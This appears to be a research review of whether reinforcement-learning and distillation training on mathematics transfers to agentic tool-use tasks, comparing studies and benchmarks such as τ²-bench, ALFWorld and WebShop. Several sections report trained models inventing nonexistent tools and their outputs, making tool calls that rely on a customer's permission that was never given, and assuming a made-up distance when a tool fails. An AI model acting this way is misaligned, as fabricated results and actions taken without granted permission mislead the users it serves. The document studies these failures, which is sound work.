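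The experiment does not isolate the effect of the interpreter, which is the obvious explanation for the difference between the two mathematics-trained copies. The text-trained copy learned from a general-purpose teacher with 30 billion parameters. The interpreter copy learned from a teacher with 4 billion parameters that had been trained with RL specifically to solve problems with Python, at first with small bonuses for successful tool calls. Each training update for the interpreter copy also used 512 attempts, compared with 128 for the text-trained copy.

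### A habit that works in one environment and fails in another

Training can also damage an agent's skills. In the clearest case in this study, training on ALFWorld lowered the model's score on τ²-bench from 41.5% to 6.6%. The trained model called a tool in 94.3% of the turns where it asked for something, compared with 0.04% for the starting model. In τ²-bench, the customer never sees text that accompanies a tool call, so the customer could not answer these requests.

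In 55.8% of its conversations, the copy made at least one call that depended on information or permission it had just requested but not received. This happened in 98 of the 100 tasks. A language model identified these calls, and a human reviewer who checked 120 of them agreed on 118.

ALFWorld may help explain the student's habit of combining questions with tool calls in the same turn. An agent there must carry out exactly one action per turn and gets all its information from the environment, so it never has to wait for a person to reply. The student did not simply copy the habit from its teacher. The teacher had also been through RL in ALFWorld, but on τ²-bench it combined questions with tool calls in only 0.67% of the relevant turns and scored 46.0%.

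Adding customer-service training to the ALFWorld training solved the problem, bringing τ²-bench to 68.9% at almost no cost in ALFWorld. Developers cannot train on every environment that their users will need, though, so Kong and colleagues also looked for a remedy that uses only ALFWorld data. For each token yₜ that the student wrote, they computed

Δₜ = log q_after(yₜ | context) − log q_before(yₜ | context)

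where q_before and q_after are the teacher's probabilities before and after its own RL in ALFWorld. A strongly negative Δ means that RL taught the teacher to avoid that token in that context. The researchers ranked the tokens in each transcript by Δ and left the lowest 5% out of the student's training. The idea was that these tokens carry habits specific to ALFWorld, while the rest carry more general skill.

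After 20 updates, a student trained on all tokens scored 11.5% on τ²-bench, and one trained without the lowest 5% of tokens scored 29.9%. The share of requests that came with a tool call fell from 97.1% to 24.3%. Leaving out a random 5% did not give the same protection. Leaving out the markers that open and close tool calls gave a τ²-bench score of only 4.9%.

The remedy is only partial, since 29.9% is still far below the model's score of 41.5% before any training. The student also learned less about ALFWorld, scoring 76.6%, compared with 80% to 86% for several other ways of choosing tokens. The training data came only from ALFWorld, but the researchers compared several cut-offs by their τ²-bench scores, so τ²-bench was not an independent test of the 5% rule.

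Applying the same filter to text-only mathematics training preserved more tool use, with attempts at 29.5% instead of 10.4%. However, accuracy with the interpreter was slightly lower, at 36.5% instead of 37.7%. More tool use is therefore not a benefit in itself, and a test of an agent has to cover both its results and how it reached them.

### Mathematics training and invented tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that mathematics training can make a model a worse agent. The researchers gave models requests that require a particular tool, but withheld that tool. One request was for the current time in Park Forest Village. A model without a clock should admit that it cannot find out, but some models made up a clock function and its output. The test covers 296 tools and has two versions. In one, the model has no tools, and in the other it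 has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, which involves no tools. As the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose, it also invented or misused tools more often in both versions of the test. The researchers plot this increase but don't state its size.

A plausible reason is that every GSM8K problem has an answer, and training rewards the model only for giving that answer, never for saying that something is missing. The same incentive could explain why text-only training made Kong and colleagues' model stop using a real interpreter. A model that makes up a tool's output or works everything out alone can reach an answer without waiting for outside information. No experiment has tested this link, and the two studies used different models and training methods.

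Yin and colleagues suspect that reasoning itself makes models more likely to invent tools. They trained two more copies of the model on tool use with RL, one that had to think before acting and one that acted directly. With no tools available, the starting model invented them in 34.8% of cases, the direct copy in 41.4% and the thinking copy in 90.2%. But the thinking copy also learned much more from its training. Its score on the training task's validation set rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the direct copy's rose only to 0.28. The amount of learning could therefore explain part of the difference.

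The thinking copy also got better at calling tools that did exist. Its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark for tool calls, rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. A benchmark that always supplies the right tool would have shown only this improvement. Telling the model not to use tools it had not been given lowered the rate at which it did so only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest answers lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered its score on the tool-use task from 0.45 to 0.34.

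It is less clear how much this matters for a working agent. Each test item is a single request, whereas an agent that calls a nonexistent tool usually gets an error message and can try something else. The effect also varies between models and, for Qwen3-8B, between test conditions. When Yin and colleagues switched on that model's thinking mode, its rate of inventing tools rose from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tools were available, and from 36.2% to 56.8% when it was offered an irrelevant one.

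### The case for a shared core of reasoning

Planning a route through a website and planning a proof both require breaking a goal into steps, checking whether a step worked and backing out of dead ends. If mathematics training strengthens these abilities, it should help agents even though the tasks look quite different.

In *Breaking the Data Barrier*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that can read images, to operate websites and phone apps from screenshots. Recorded examples of such work are scarce, so they first trained the model on 150,000 examples from another domain, then fine-tuned it on about 56,000 examples of operating websites and phones. When the other domain was text-only mathematics problems, success rose from 6.2% to 10.9% on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and from 9.0% to 14.4% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. Training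 on reading screens, which seems far more relevant, helped less on WebArena (7.1%) and about as much on AndroidWorld (14.0%).

One WebArena task was to post a question on a discussion site. Both the model with mathematics training and the one without it went to a wrong page. The model without the training scrolled up and down until it gave up. The mathematics-trained model noticed that the page had no clear submit button, looked for one and found it. It recovered from an error, a skill that mathematics training supposedly does not affect.

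The result depends on how the model was trained, though. In their main runs, Zhang and colleagues mixed the website and phone examples into the mathematics stage. When they kept the mathematics separate, AndroidWorld success was 9.0%, the same as without any mathematics. WebArena success still rose, to 9.0%, but average progress on each task fell slightly. Mixing may also have given the model more practice on the agentic examples than the model without a mathematics stage got. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives both 10.9% and 8.5% as the WebArena score of what appears to be the same mathematics-trained model.

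Training on questions about charts and documents raised AndroidWorld success to 15.3%, more than training on text-only mathematics did. Every model in the study was also trained on agentic examples afterwards. The results show that mathematics can prepare a model to learn to act from a small number of examples, but mathematics alone may still do little.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) similarly report that training a model to follow complicated instructions worked better if the model had already been through RL on mathematics, science and puzzles. Amazon also eventually added a stage of RL on problems with checkable answers before its training on web tasks. In the examples it describes, the resulting agents checked for pop-up windows and looked at the relevant part of a page before answering, while agents trained on web tasks alone tended to stop too early.

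Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics from DAPO-Math-17K, either alone or together with practice at acting in Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. In their preferred version, a solver graded every move in the games, giving +1 for a move it would have made, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal move or a wrong entry in Sudoku. None of the models was trained on ALFWorld or WebShop, and the one trained on mathematics and graded games did best on both. It also had the highest average on seven mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, at 52.8% compared with 49.3% for mathematics alone. Part of the advantage may reflect more training, because the games were added to the same amount of mathematics. Still, the improvement suggests that mathematics alone did not supply everything that transfers.

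### Agentic scores can change while mathematics stands still

*Rufus-Air* documents each stage of a complete post-training process. Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an openly available model with 106 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran reinforcement learning on reasoning, programming and instruction-following, then trained the model to act as an agent.

The first agentic stage used about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments, each with its own database and tools. The model earned a reward if the database ended up in the right state.

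| Benchmark | Before the agentic stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (tasks across 36 real tool servers) | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 87.1 | 87.6 |

The agentic scores rose by 8 and 10 points while the mathematics score rose by half a point. A researcher who tracked only AIME would have concluded that this stage did almost nothing. These results do not show that improving mathematics leaves agentic scores unchanged, because Chang and colleagues did not measure agentic benchmarks immediately before and after the reasoning RL stage. AIME scores also fell slightly during that stage, from 90.0% to 87.4% on the 2026 exam.

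Finished models with similar mathematics scores can also differ widely on agentic tasks. Chang and colleagues compared Rufus-Air with GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, which two other developers had post-trained from the same base model. Under the same test conditions, Rufus-Air scored 86.7% on AIME 2026, GLM-4.5-Air 86.5% and INTELLECT-3 82.6%. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, they scored 93.0%, 32.7% and 40.8% respectively. Rufus-Air's training data included a public collection made for τ²-bench's kind of task, which may explain much of its lead, but the mathematics scores did not reflect that advantage.

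Agentic work also requires a model to use several skills at once. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills learned separately combine. Wang, Zhou and colleagues distilled programming and tool use from a stronger teacher into Qwen3-8B, with separate data for each skill. On tests of the separate skills, the student reached 96.6% of the teacher's average score. The researchers then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent needs both skills together to fix 500 real software issues. The student solved 8.05%, up from 6.63% before training, while the teacher solved 9.84%.

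The student closed less than half of the gap to its teacher on the combined task, although it nearly matched the teacher on the parts. The comparison somewhat overstates what the student learned on the parts, because a student that starts with a high score is already close to its teacher before training. The rise of 1.42 percentage points is also small, about seven issues out of 500, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the training to see how much the result varies.

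A similar pattern appeared in tests without an agent. After training on mathematics and on long documents, the student model's score rose from 83.4% to 95.5% on GSM8K and from 40.5% to 56.2% on a long-document benchmark. But it gained only 5 points on one test of mathematics within long texts and lost 1 point on another. If better mathematics does not reliably help with mathematics in a long document, there is little reason to assume that it will help with a long series of actions.

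### Famous proofs and freelance projects

By late 2026, AI could settle mathematical questions that had defeated specialists for years, but a leading agent still fell short of a human professional on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the index, which measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's.

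This shows that ability is uneven, but it does not measure transfer. The proof and the freelance score come from different companies' systems. They also have no common scale, since one is a single success on a problem chosen for its importance and the other is an average over many projects. Neither result shows how either system would have done with less mathematics in its training.

Improvement in agents over time doesn't show whether mathematics contributed to it either. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on the index's freelance projects. Models became much better at mathematics over the same year, but much else about them changed too. To find out what mathematics contributed, a developer would have to train one model further on mathematics alone and test it on the freelance projects before and after.

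## Whether a training method that wins on mathematics also wins on agentic tasks

Suppose training method A beats method B when a team trains copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics. A second team wants a customer-service agent and can train fresh copies of the same starting model on customer-service tasks, using A or B. The mathematics result helps this team choose only if A also beats B on those tasks. Experiments that train models on mathematics and test them on agentic tasks don't show whether it does, because a method could work well with customer-service data even if the model it trained on mathematics makes a poor agent.

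### When every attempt fails

GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts per group and a 50% success rate, under 1% of groups give no signal. At a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups (0.95⁸) give no signal because every attempt fails. Long tasks can easily have success rates that low. For example, an agent that gets each of 20 necessary steps right 86% of the time completes only about 5% of its tasks.

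Developers often discard these groups and draw new ones until the batch is full. At a 5% success rate, that takes about 24 attempts for each useful group of eight, which uses a lot of compute if every attempt is a long conversation.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of groups without a signal on programming problems, using four sizes of Qwen3.5. The share was 98% for the smallest model and between 37% and 41% for the others. The formula predicts less than 6% for any success rate between 30% and 70%, but it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If a model solves half its tasks 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, its average success rate is 50%, but 66% of groups give no signal.

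Distillation scores every token, even in a failed attempt, so it should have an advantage over GRPO when success is rare. Not every kind of distillation has this advantage. In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher after seeing extra information, such as a correct solution. One version that Zhang and colleagues tested takes that solution from a successful attempt in the group, so, like GRPO, it has to discard groups in which every attempt failed.

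Agentic tasks can be easier than mathematics problems. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model in the same study solved 49% of the ALFWorld tasks and 13% of the mathematics problems. The shortage of signal depends on the model's starting success rate, which a team can measure before choosing a method.

### Long episodes and unfamiliar states

A method also has to decide how much of what happens later to blame on an early token. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, analyse this choice for distillation. Let rₜ be log p − log q for the token at position t, where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. The update for that token then has the weight

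rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 1, each token is scored on itself and everything after it, which matches the true objective. Setting γ = 0 scores each token only on itself, which is biased but much less noisy. For a response of T tokens, the worst-case bound on the variance then grows with T² instead of T⁴. In a toy experiment, a small network was trained to move a point along a line towards a target. The point moved in the right direction with γ = 0 but often drifted off course with γ = 1.

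Most implementations therefore use γ = 0. If an agent fails to check an order's status, the omission may cause a problem ten turns later, but this objective penalises it only if the teacher assigns low probability to the words the agent produces instead of checking. A method that works well with this shortcut on mathematics could lose its advantage when early actions have consequences many turns later.

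The teacher's judgement can also fail in situations the student has created. In mathematics training, Fu and colleagues saw a student get stuck repeating words, and the teacher still assigned the repetition high probability. An agent's mistakes change the environment as well as the text. If an agent cancels the wrong order, for example, the teacher has to judge a conversation it might never have produced itself. Fu and colleagues' ALFWorld teacher had been trained with RL in ALFWorld, but a developer working in a new environment may have no such teacher.

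Finally, the environment's text pushes the model's own words to later positions, even though training normally skips the environment's text. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) limits responses to 1,024 tokens during training. A similar limit on a whole episode could leave the later turns untrained.

### One algorithm in chemistry and mathematics

The ranking of two training methods can reverse between subjects even when the tasks involve no environment. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with SDPO, a self-distillation algorithm. In chemistry training logs from SDPO's developers, scores rise quickly under SDPO while answers get much shorter than under GRPO. When Kim and colleagues ran SDPO on DAPO-Math-17K, answers also got shorter, but scores fell. Starting from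 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO lowered it by about 40%.

Their explanation is that SDPO trains the model to stop expressing doubt. They counted how often ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in answers to 100 problems. The model used them 182.5 times per answer when it worked alone and 8.8 times when it could see a full solution. A teacher that can see the solution expresses little doubt, so a student trained to imitate it learns to check its work less. In one AIME problem about filling a grid with digits, the GRPO-trained model rechecked the conditions and correctly counted 45 arrangements. The SDPO-trained model dropped the condition that the top row must sum to 8 and answered 1,000.

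Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by changing GRPO. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten words, they set that token's advantage to −0.5 or lower, even if the answer was correct. Answers got shorter and scores fell, though less than under SDPO. This is evidence that using the words helps the model score higher, but penalising any common words in correct answers might also lower scores. A run that penalised ten other words of similar frequency would separate the two effects.

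Kim and colleagues suggest that the same change does not hurt in chemistry because the problems are less varied. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions are of the same types. The mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems come from elsewhere. The researchers tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. Since all the problems were mathematics, the breadth of the training set alone was enough to change which method did better in training. However, on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, SDPO stayed below the starting model even with the full set.

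ALFWorld, like the chemistry set, has six types of task. If Kim and colleagues are right, self-distillation should do better relative to GRPO in a narrow environment like this than in mathematics.

### Three comparisons of the same methods

Three studies train with several methods on both mathematics and some form of tool use or interaction.

Yu and colleagues propose preference-based self-distillation (PBSD). A teacher copy of the model sees a reference solution and writes a response y⁺, while the student writes y⁻ without it. Training minimises −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and

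m = β · [ log( p(y⁺) / q(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / q(y⁻) ) ]

This raises the probability of the teacher's response relative to the student's. The researchers compared PBSD with six other methods, including SFT, GRPO and on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which matches the teacher token by token.

Zhang and colleagues tested GRPO, OPSD and RLSD, a hybrid of the first two, each with and without an added objective called self-retrospection distillation (SRD). In SRD, the model predicts how a task might go wrong, and a teacher copy that has seen the finished attempt and the correct answer scores that prediction.

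The usual training objective compares teacher and student on one token. Fu and colleagues instead compared them over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. They tested both objectives with and without masking, which ignores special tokens that the two models write differently.

A simple way to compare the rankings is to check, for every pair of methods, whether the one with the better mathematics average also did better on the agentic test. If the rankings were unrelated, they would agree on about half the pairs.

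| Study and model size | Agentic test | Pairs in the same order | Best on mathematics | Best on agentic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 8B | Tool calls | 18 of 21 | PBSD | PBSD |
| Yu and colleagues, 4B | Tool calls | 14 of 21 | PBSD | PBSD |
| Yu and colleagues, 1.7B | Tool calls | 9 of 21 | PBSD | PBSD |
| Zhang and colleagues, 4B | ALFWorld | 13 of 15 | GRPO + SRD | GRPO + SRD |
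| Zhang and colleagues, 4B | WebShop | 10 of 15 | GRPO + SRD | RLSD + SRD |
| Zhang and colleagues, 9B | ALFWorld | 13 of 15, one tie | GRPO + SRD | GRPO + SRD |
| Zhang and colleagues, 9B | WebShop | 5 of 15 | GRPO + SRD | OPSD |
| Fu and colleagues, 7B | ALFWorld | 5 of 6 | New objective, unmasked | New objective, masked |

Training methods rank in much the same order on ALFWorld as on mathematics, but the rankings agree poorly on WebShop. For tool calls, the agreement with mathematics weakens as the models get smaller. At 1.7 billion parameters, a hybrid method called SRPO came second on mathematics, 6.6 points above the starting model, but gained nothing on tool calls. SFT came last on mathematics but beat SRPO by 2.8 points on tool calls.

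Much of the agreement comes from the methods each team proposed. Researchers are more likely to publish a method that wins everywhere, and they usually know best how to set up their own. Without PBSD and the SRD variants, the first two studies have 57 pairs, of which 29 keep their order, about what chance would give. The pairs overlap and many of the differences are tiny, so this doesn't prove that the rankings are unrelated, but it gives a team choosing between established methods little reason to rely on mathematics results.

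Two self-distillation methods, OPSD and SDPO, show opposite patterns when compared with GRPO. In Yu and colleagues' study, OPSD beat GRPO on mathematics at all three model sizes and lost to it on tool calls at all three. Kim and colleagues report that SDPO lost to GRPO on mathematics in their own runs but had beaten it on tool use in experiments by SDPO's developers. Both sets of tool-use tasks derive from ToolAlpaca, but the implementations differ. Yu and colleagues train only a small set of added weights and follow OPSD in using short responses, whereas Kim and colleagues update the whole model on long ones. Two methods with the same basic idea can therefore rank differently for reasons that have little to do with the domain.

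Zhang and colleagues' results fit the prediction about narrow environments in three of four cases. At 9 billion parameters, OPSD trailed GRPO by 15.4 points on mathematics but by only 3.3 on ALFWorld, and it led by 13.7 on WebShop. At 4 billion, OPSD again did better against GRPO on WebShop than on mathematics, but it did worse on ALFWorld than on mathematics.

### What the agentic tests measured

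The WebShop reversal may partly come from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues call their figures pass rates, but with eight attempts at each of 100 shopping tasks, a pass rate must be a multiple of 0.125 percentage points, and a figure such as 75.34 is not. Another table in the paper labels the same figures "Score", so they are probably WebShop's task score, which gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements. The two measures can differ a lot. One of Fu and colleagues' models had a task score of 73.0 and a success rate of 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs rewarded only complete success, so GRPO might have done better on success rate than on the reported score, which fell from 86.8 to 78.1 after GRPO training for the 9-billion-parameter model.

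Yu and colleagues' tool-use test has only 94 examples, so each accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of the score. The test is also barely agentic. In a typical example, the user asks for a flight from San Francisco to Seattle next Tuesday after 6pm, and the model has to fill in a single call to a flight-search tool. The model doesn't have to read a result, recover from an error or decide when to stop.

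Fu and colleagues' ALFWorld scores are all consistent with a test of 128 episodes. If the test was that size, the masked version, at 97.7%, succeeded in three more episodes than the unmasked version, at 95.3%.

Studies also differ in how they test mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' models solved mathematics problems with tools over several turns, which is closer to agentic work than the usual test. The agreement they found between mathematics and ALFWorld results may therefore overstate how well a text-only mathematics result would predict performance on ALFWorld.

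Zhang and colleagues trained and tested models in the same two interactive environments. In ALFWorld, they trained on 400 games and tested on 100 others with new rooms and object positions. In WebShop, they held out shopping requests but kept the same shop. The results show which method learns these environments best, but a model trained with that method could still do badly in a different environment, as Kong and colleagues' ALFWorld-trained model did at customer service.

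Even within ALFWorld, the best method depends on the task. Adding SRD to RLSD raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate from 62.8% to 68.5%, but lowered it from 61.5% to 53.1% on tasks with two objects. Zhang and colleagues tested eight SRD variants of this model, and none improved on its baseline in all six task types.

### The appeal to a general principle

A training method that corrects a general fault should arguably carry over from mathematics to agentic tasks. For example, groups that provide no training signal are a problem in any domain, and so is a signal that depends on a single token.

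The evidence for this is better than the evidence for rankings of whole methods. Zhang and colleagues added SRD to three methods at two model sizes, and it raised the ALFWorld score in all six cases and the WebShop score in five. Fu and colleagues' new objective beat the old one on mathematics, ALFWorld and WebShop. When Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding and instruction-following data, PBSD also had the best score on three of the four benchmarks for those tasks.

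The size of a gain is less predictable than its direction. At 9 billion parameters, adding SRD to OPSD raised its score by 17.2 points on mathematics and 3.3 on ALFWorld, while adding it to RLSD raised its score by 6.9 points on mathematics and 11.0 on ALFWorld. Small design choices also matter. One variant of Fu and colleagues' objective, which adds the student's own token to the teacher's 32 tokens, had the highest mathematics average of five variants (42.9%) when the model trained on mathematics alone. When training alternated between mathematics and ALFWorld, its mathematics average was 26.9%, the lowest of the five and below the untrained model's 28.2%.

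PBSD depends on the assumption that extra information makes the teacher's response better than the student's. That is reasonable when a mathematics problem comes with a worked solution. In a τ²-bench task, knowing the correct final database helps less, because an agent needs to learn the steps that produce it.

More convincing evidence would show that the fault exists in the new domain and that the gain is largest where the fault is worst. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this on programming problems, training without discarding any groups. For the smallest model, where 98% of groups gave no signal, GRPO ended at 0.0% success in training, and GRPO with SRD reached 60.6%. A better test would repeat this comparison across several agentic environments. It should include a baseline that gets the same extra information, because SRD's teacher sees correct answers that GRPO uses only to compute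 rewards.

Each method would also need equal tuning in each domain, because the best setting for mathematics can be the worst for programming. Zhang and colleagues tried four weights for SRD in the training objective. A weight of 1.0 gave the best score on AIME 2024, 72.1%, but the worst on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, 48.8%. A weight of 0.01 gave 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 57.3% on LiveCodeBench.

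## What makes an agentic task out of domain

Whether a task is out of domain depends on what the model was trained on. The retail tasks of τ²-bench are out of domain for a model fine-tuned only on mathematics, but they are much closer to the training data of Rufus-Air, which included a collection made for that kind of task. Anyone making a claim about out-of-domain performance therefore has to state which training they mean.

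In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL on grid puzzles with hidden rules and tested them on puzzles with different rules. Some of the rules come from a published video game, so a model may have read about them during pre-training. The researchers therefore specify that "held-out" refers only to the RL training.

### Unseen tasks and unseen environments

Liu and colleagues formally separate two kinds of test. Let Tₑ be the set of tasks in environment e. For an in-domain test, they divide each environment's tasks into two sets with no task in common:

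Tₑ = Tₑ(train) ∪ Tₑ(test), with Tₑ(train) ∩ Tₑ(test) = ∅

For an out-of-domain test, they divide the environments instead. If E(train) and E(test) are the sets of environments used for training and testing, then

E(train) ∩ E(test) = ∅

Under this definition, a split that a benchmark labels "out-of-domain" can count as in-domain. For example, Liu and colleagues use ALFWorld's "out-of-domain" split for their in-domain test because its tasks still take place in ALFWorld.

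Whether a task is out of domain depends on what counts as one environment. Liu and colleagues describe a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain, although a stricter reader could call the two sites different environments. Labeling a task in-domain or out-of-domain also doesn't show how much has changed, so researchers need to describe the change.

### Seven dimensions

Suppose a developer trains an agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks, such as Hernandez's request about his air purifier. A test could then differ from the training in at least seven ways:

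- Task instance: another customer asks about another order.
- Difficulty: the request has more conditions or takes more steps.
- Subject matter: the customer wants to change a flight.
- Tools or action format: the order look-up has a new name, or the agent has to write a program instead of filling in a tool call.
- Observations: the order record arrives as a screenshot or a text log.
- Interaction rules: the customer has tools too, and the agent must talk him through using them.
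- Scaffold: the program around the model supplies a different prompt, memory or limit on turns.

Many benchmarks change several of these at once. τ²-bench's telecom tasks have a new subject, new tools and a customer who can act, so you can't tell from a low score alone which change caused it.

Ning and colleagues test some of the changes separately. Four of their validation games combine trained rules in new ways, and four use rules that were absent from training. They also gave models the raw grid instead of a text drawing of the board. Several models did much worse with the raw grid, while Claude Opus 5 did about as well as it had with the drawing.

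Even a small feature of the interface may affect transfer. According to Liu and Sjoqvist, Xi and colleagues say that agents trained in BabyAI transfer poorly because they see a list of valid actions at every turn. An agent that always chooses from a list may never learn to work out which actions are possible.

### Changing one thing at a time

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many of these dimensions separately. They call their setting OpenAgent and distinguish shifts in the user's queries, the available actions, the observations, and the whole domain.

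The sandbox is a simulated map service for Beijing. Its database lists places with their phone numbers, coordinates, districts and categories, and the names and numbers are scrambled so that a model cannot answer from memory. Twelve tools each turn one kind of information into another. No tool finds a phone number from a name, so the agent must look up the place's coordinates by name and then use them to find the phone number. Other tools calculate distances and ticket prices. Tasks take between one and six steps.

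The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks, once with SFT for 800 steps and once with GRPO for 280. GRPO gave 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the correct format. The 880 test tasks use different places but the same tools and the same mix of task lengths, so without further changes they are only new instances of the same kind of task.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Where a change affects individual tools, the figure is the average of three tests, each altering a different tool.

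| Change in the test | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Irrelevant text around the request | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tool renamed with a synonym | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool renamed with a random code | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar tool name, new function | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Results in a different text format | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Tool fails with an error message | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
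| Tool fails and names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Order of tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Map service becomes a medical service | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Both trained models beat the starting model in every row, so part of what they learned still helped after every change. But the losses are large, and the rows for individual tools understate them because the scores include tasks that do not need the altered tool.

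How different a test looks from the training tasks is a poor guide to how hard it is. The RL model lost only 3.5 points on the medical version, which changes the requests, tool names and records but not how the tools fit together. For example, a tool that found the coordinates of a place now finds those of a clinic. Reversing the order of the tools lowered the RL model's score by 48 points, even though the subject stayed the same. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number back to a name. Both models often followed this order in the reversed test, although the documentation gave the new one.

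The SFT result for reversed tools is also unstable, so a single checkpoint can be misleading. The SFT model solved 13.4% of these tasks after 400 steps and 15.1% after 600, both lower than the starting model's score, but 39.7% after 800.

When a tool failed and the error message named its replacement, the RL model usually used it. The RL model did much worse when the message reported only the failure. The SFT model scored about the same in both cases. In one transcript, the distance tool returned an error message stating that it now required "mode 3". The RL model repeated the call with mode 3, while the SFT model made up a meaning for the number and looked up something else.

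Lv and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model to read descriptions and feedback, while SFT teaches it to repeat familiar sequences. That fits most of the table, but not the row for irrelevant text, where the RL model lost 30 points and the SFT model lost 7, so neither method was more robust on every dimension.

The researchers also made some tasks unsolvable by removing a necessary detail from the request or making a necessary tool fail with no alternative. When a tool failed permanently, the starting model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the SFT model 0.2%. The RL model often recognised the failure but seldom refused. In one case it noted that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. As with GSM8K in Yin and colleagues' study, every training task had an answer, so neither form of training rewarded refusal.

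Lv and colleagues found the same trends after replacing the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retraining both models, so the simulation alone does not explain these failures.

### When the training resembles the test

Lv and colleagues address this problem by altering about 30% of the SFT examples. In some, a tool returns an unexpected message and the agent recovers. In others, a tool fails permanently and the agent refuses. The rest have renamed tools and reworded descriptions.

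The next table shows the relative loss of accuracy on two tests, compared with the unchanged tasks, and the refusal rate when a tool fails permanently. All figures are percentages.

| Altered examples in training | Loss: familiar name, new function | Loss: replacement named | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 45.3 | 0.2 |
| Unexpected messages | 30.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Permanent failures | 38.9 | 36.5 | 99.2 |
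| Renamed tools | 14.9 | 34.2 | 2.1 |
| All three | 4.1 | 5.3 | 99.6 |

Each kind of altered training example helped most on the test it resembled. Practice with unexpected messages nearly removed the loss on redirected tools but barely affected refusals, while practice with permanent failures helped with refusals but barely affected redirected tools. Some benefit carried over between tests, since renaming tools in training also helped when a familiar name had a new function.

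The altered training examples that Lv and colleagues describe include tools that redirect the agent and tool names replaced by synonyms. The test has both, although they say they generated the examples without knowing its specific variations. After such training, a redirected tool is a new instance of a familiar problem rather than a new interaction rule. The training is useful to a developer who can foresee what will change, but its results are weaker evidence that the agent can handle changes nobody anticipated.

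It is also unclear whether the remedy helps with reversed tools. The paper reports a loss of 28.0% for ordinary SFT on that test, which falls to 9.8% with the remedy. However, the figures for ordinary SFT match the paper's detailed results for the medical service. Its detailed results for reversed tools show a loss of 52%.

### The same game in a different scaffold

A scaffold can make a familiar task unfamiliar without changing the environment. *Playing with Fire* (2026) tests this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Scaffolds for Hanabi can vary widely in how much of the work they do for the model. For example, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal prompt with one that included deductions already worked out by a program.

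*Playing with Fire* uses three scaffolds that differ in how much of the game's state they show and how much reasoning they leave to the model. RL produced large gains for a 4-billion-parameter model on scaffolds that supplied a lot of information, but the gains did not carry over to a held-out scaffold that required basic knowledge of the game. Further RL on one scaffold could also make the model worse on another that it had already trained on.

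A model with 120 billion parameters, trained similarly, improved on all the held-out scaffolds. It had also been better at Hanabi before RL, and the researchers suggest that this prior competence allowed the transfer. The comparison supports that explanation but can't separate the effect of competence from that of size. A cleaner test would be to teach the small model the game first and then repeat the RL.

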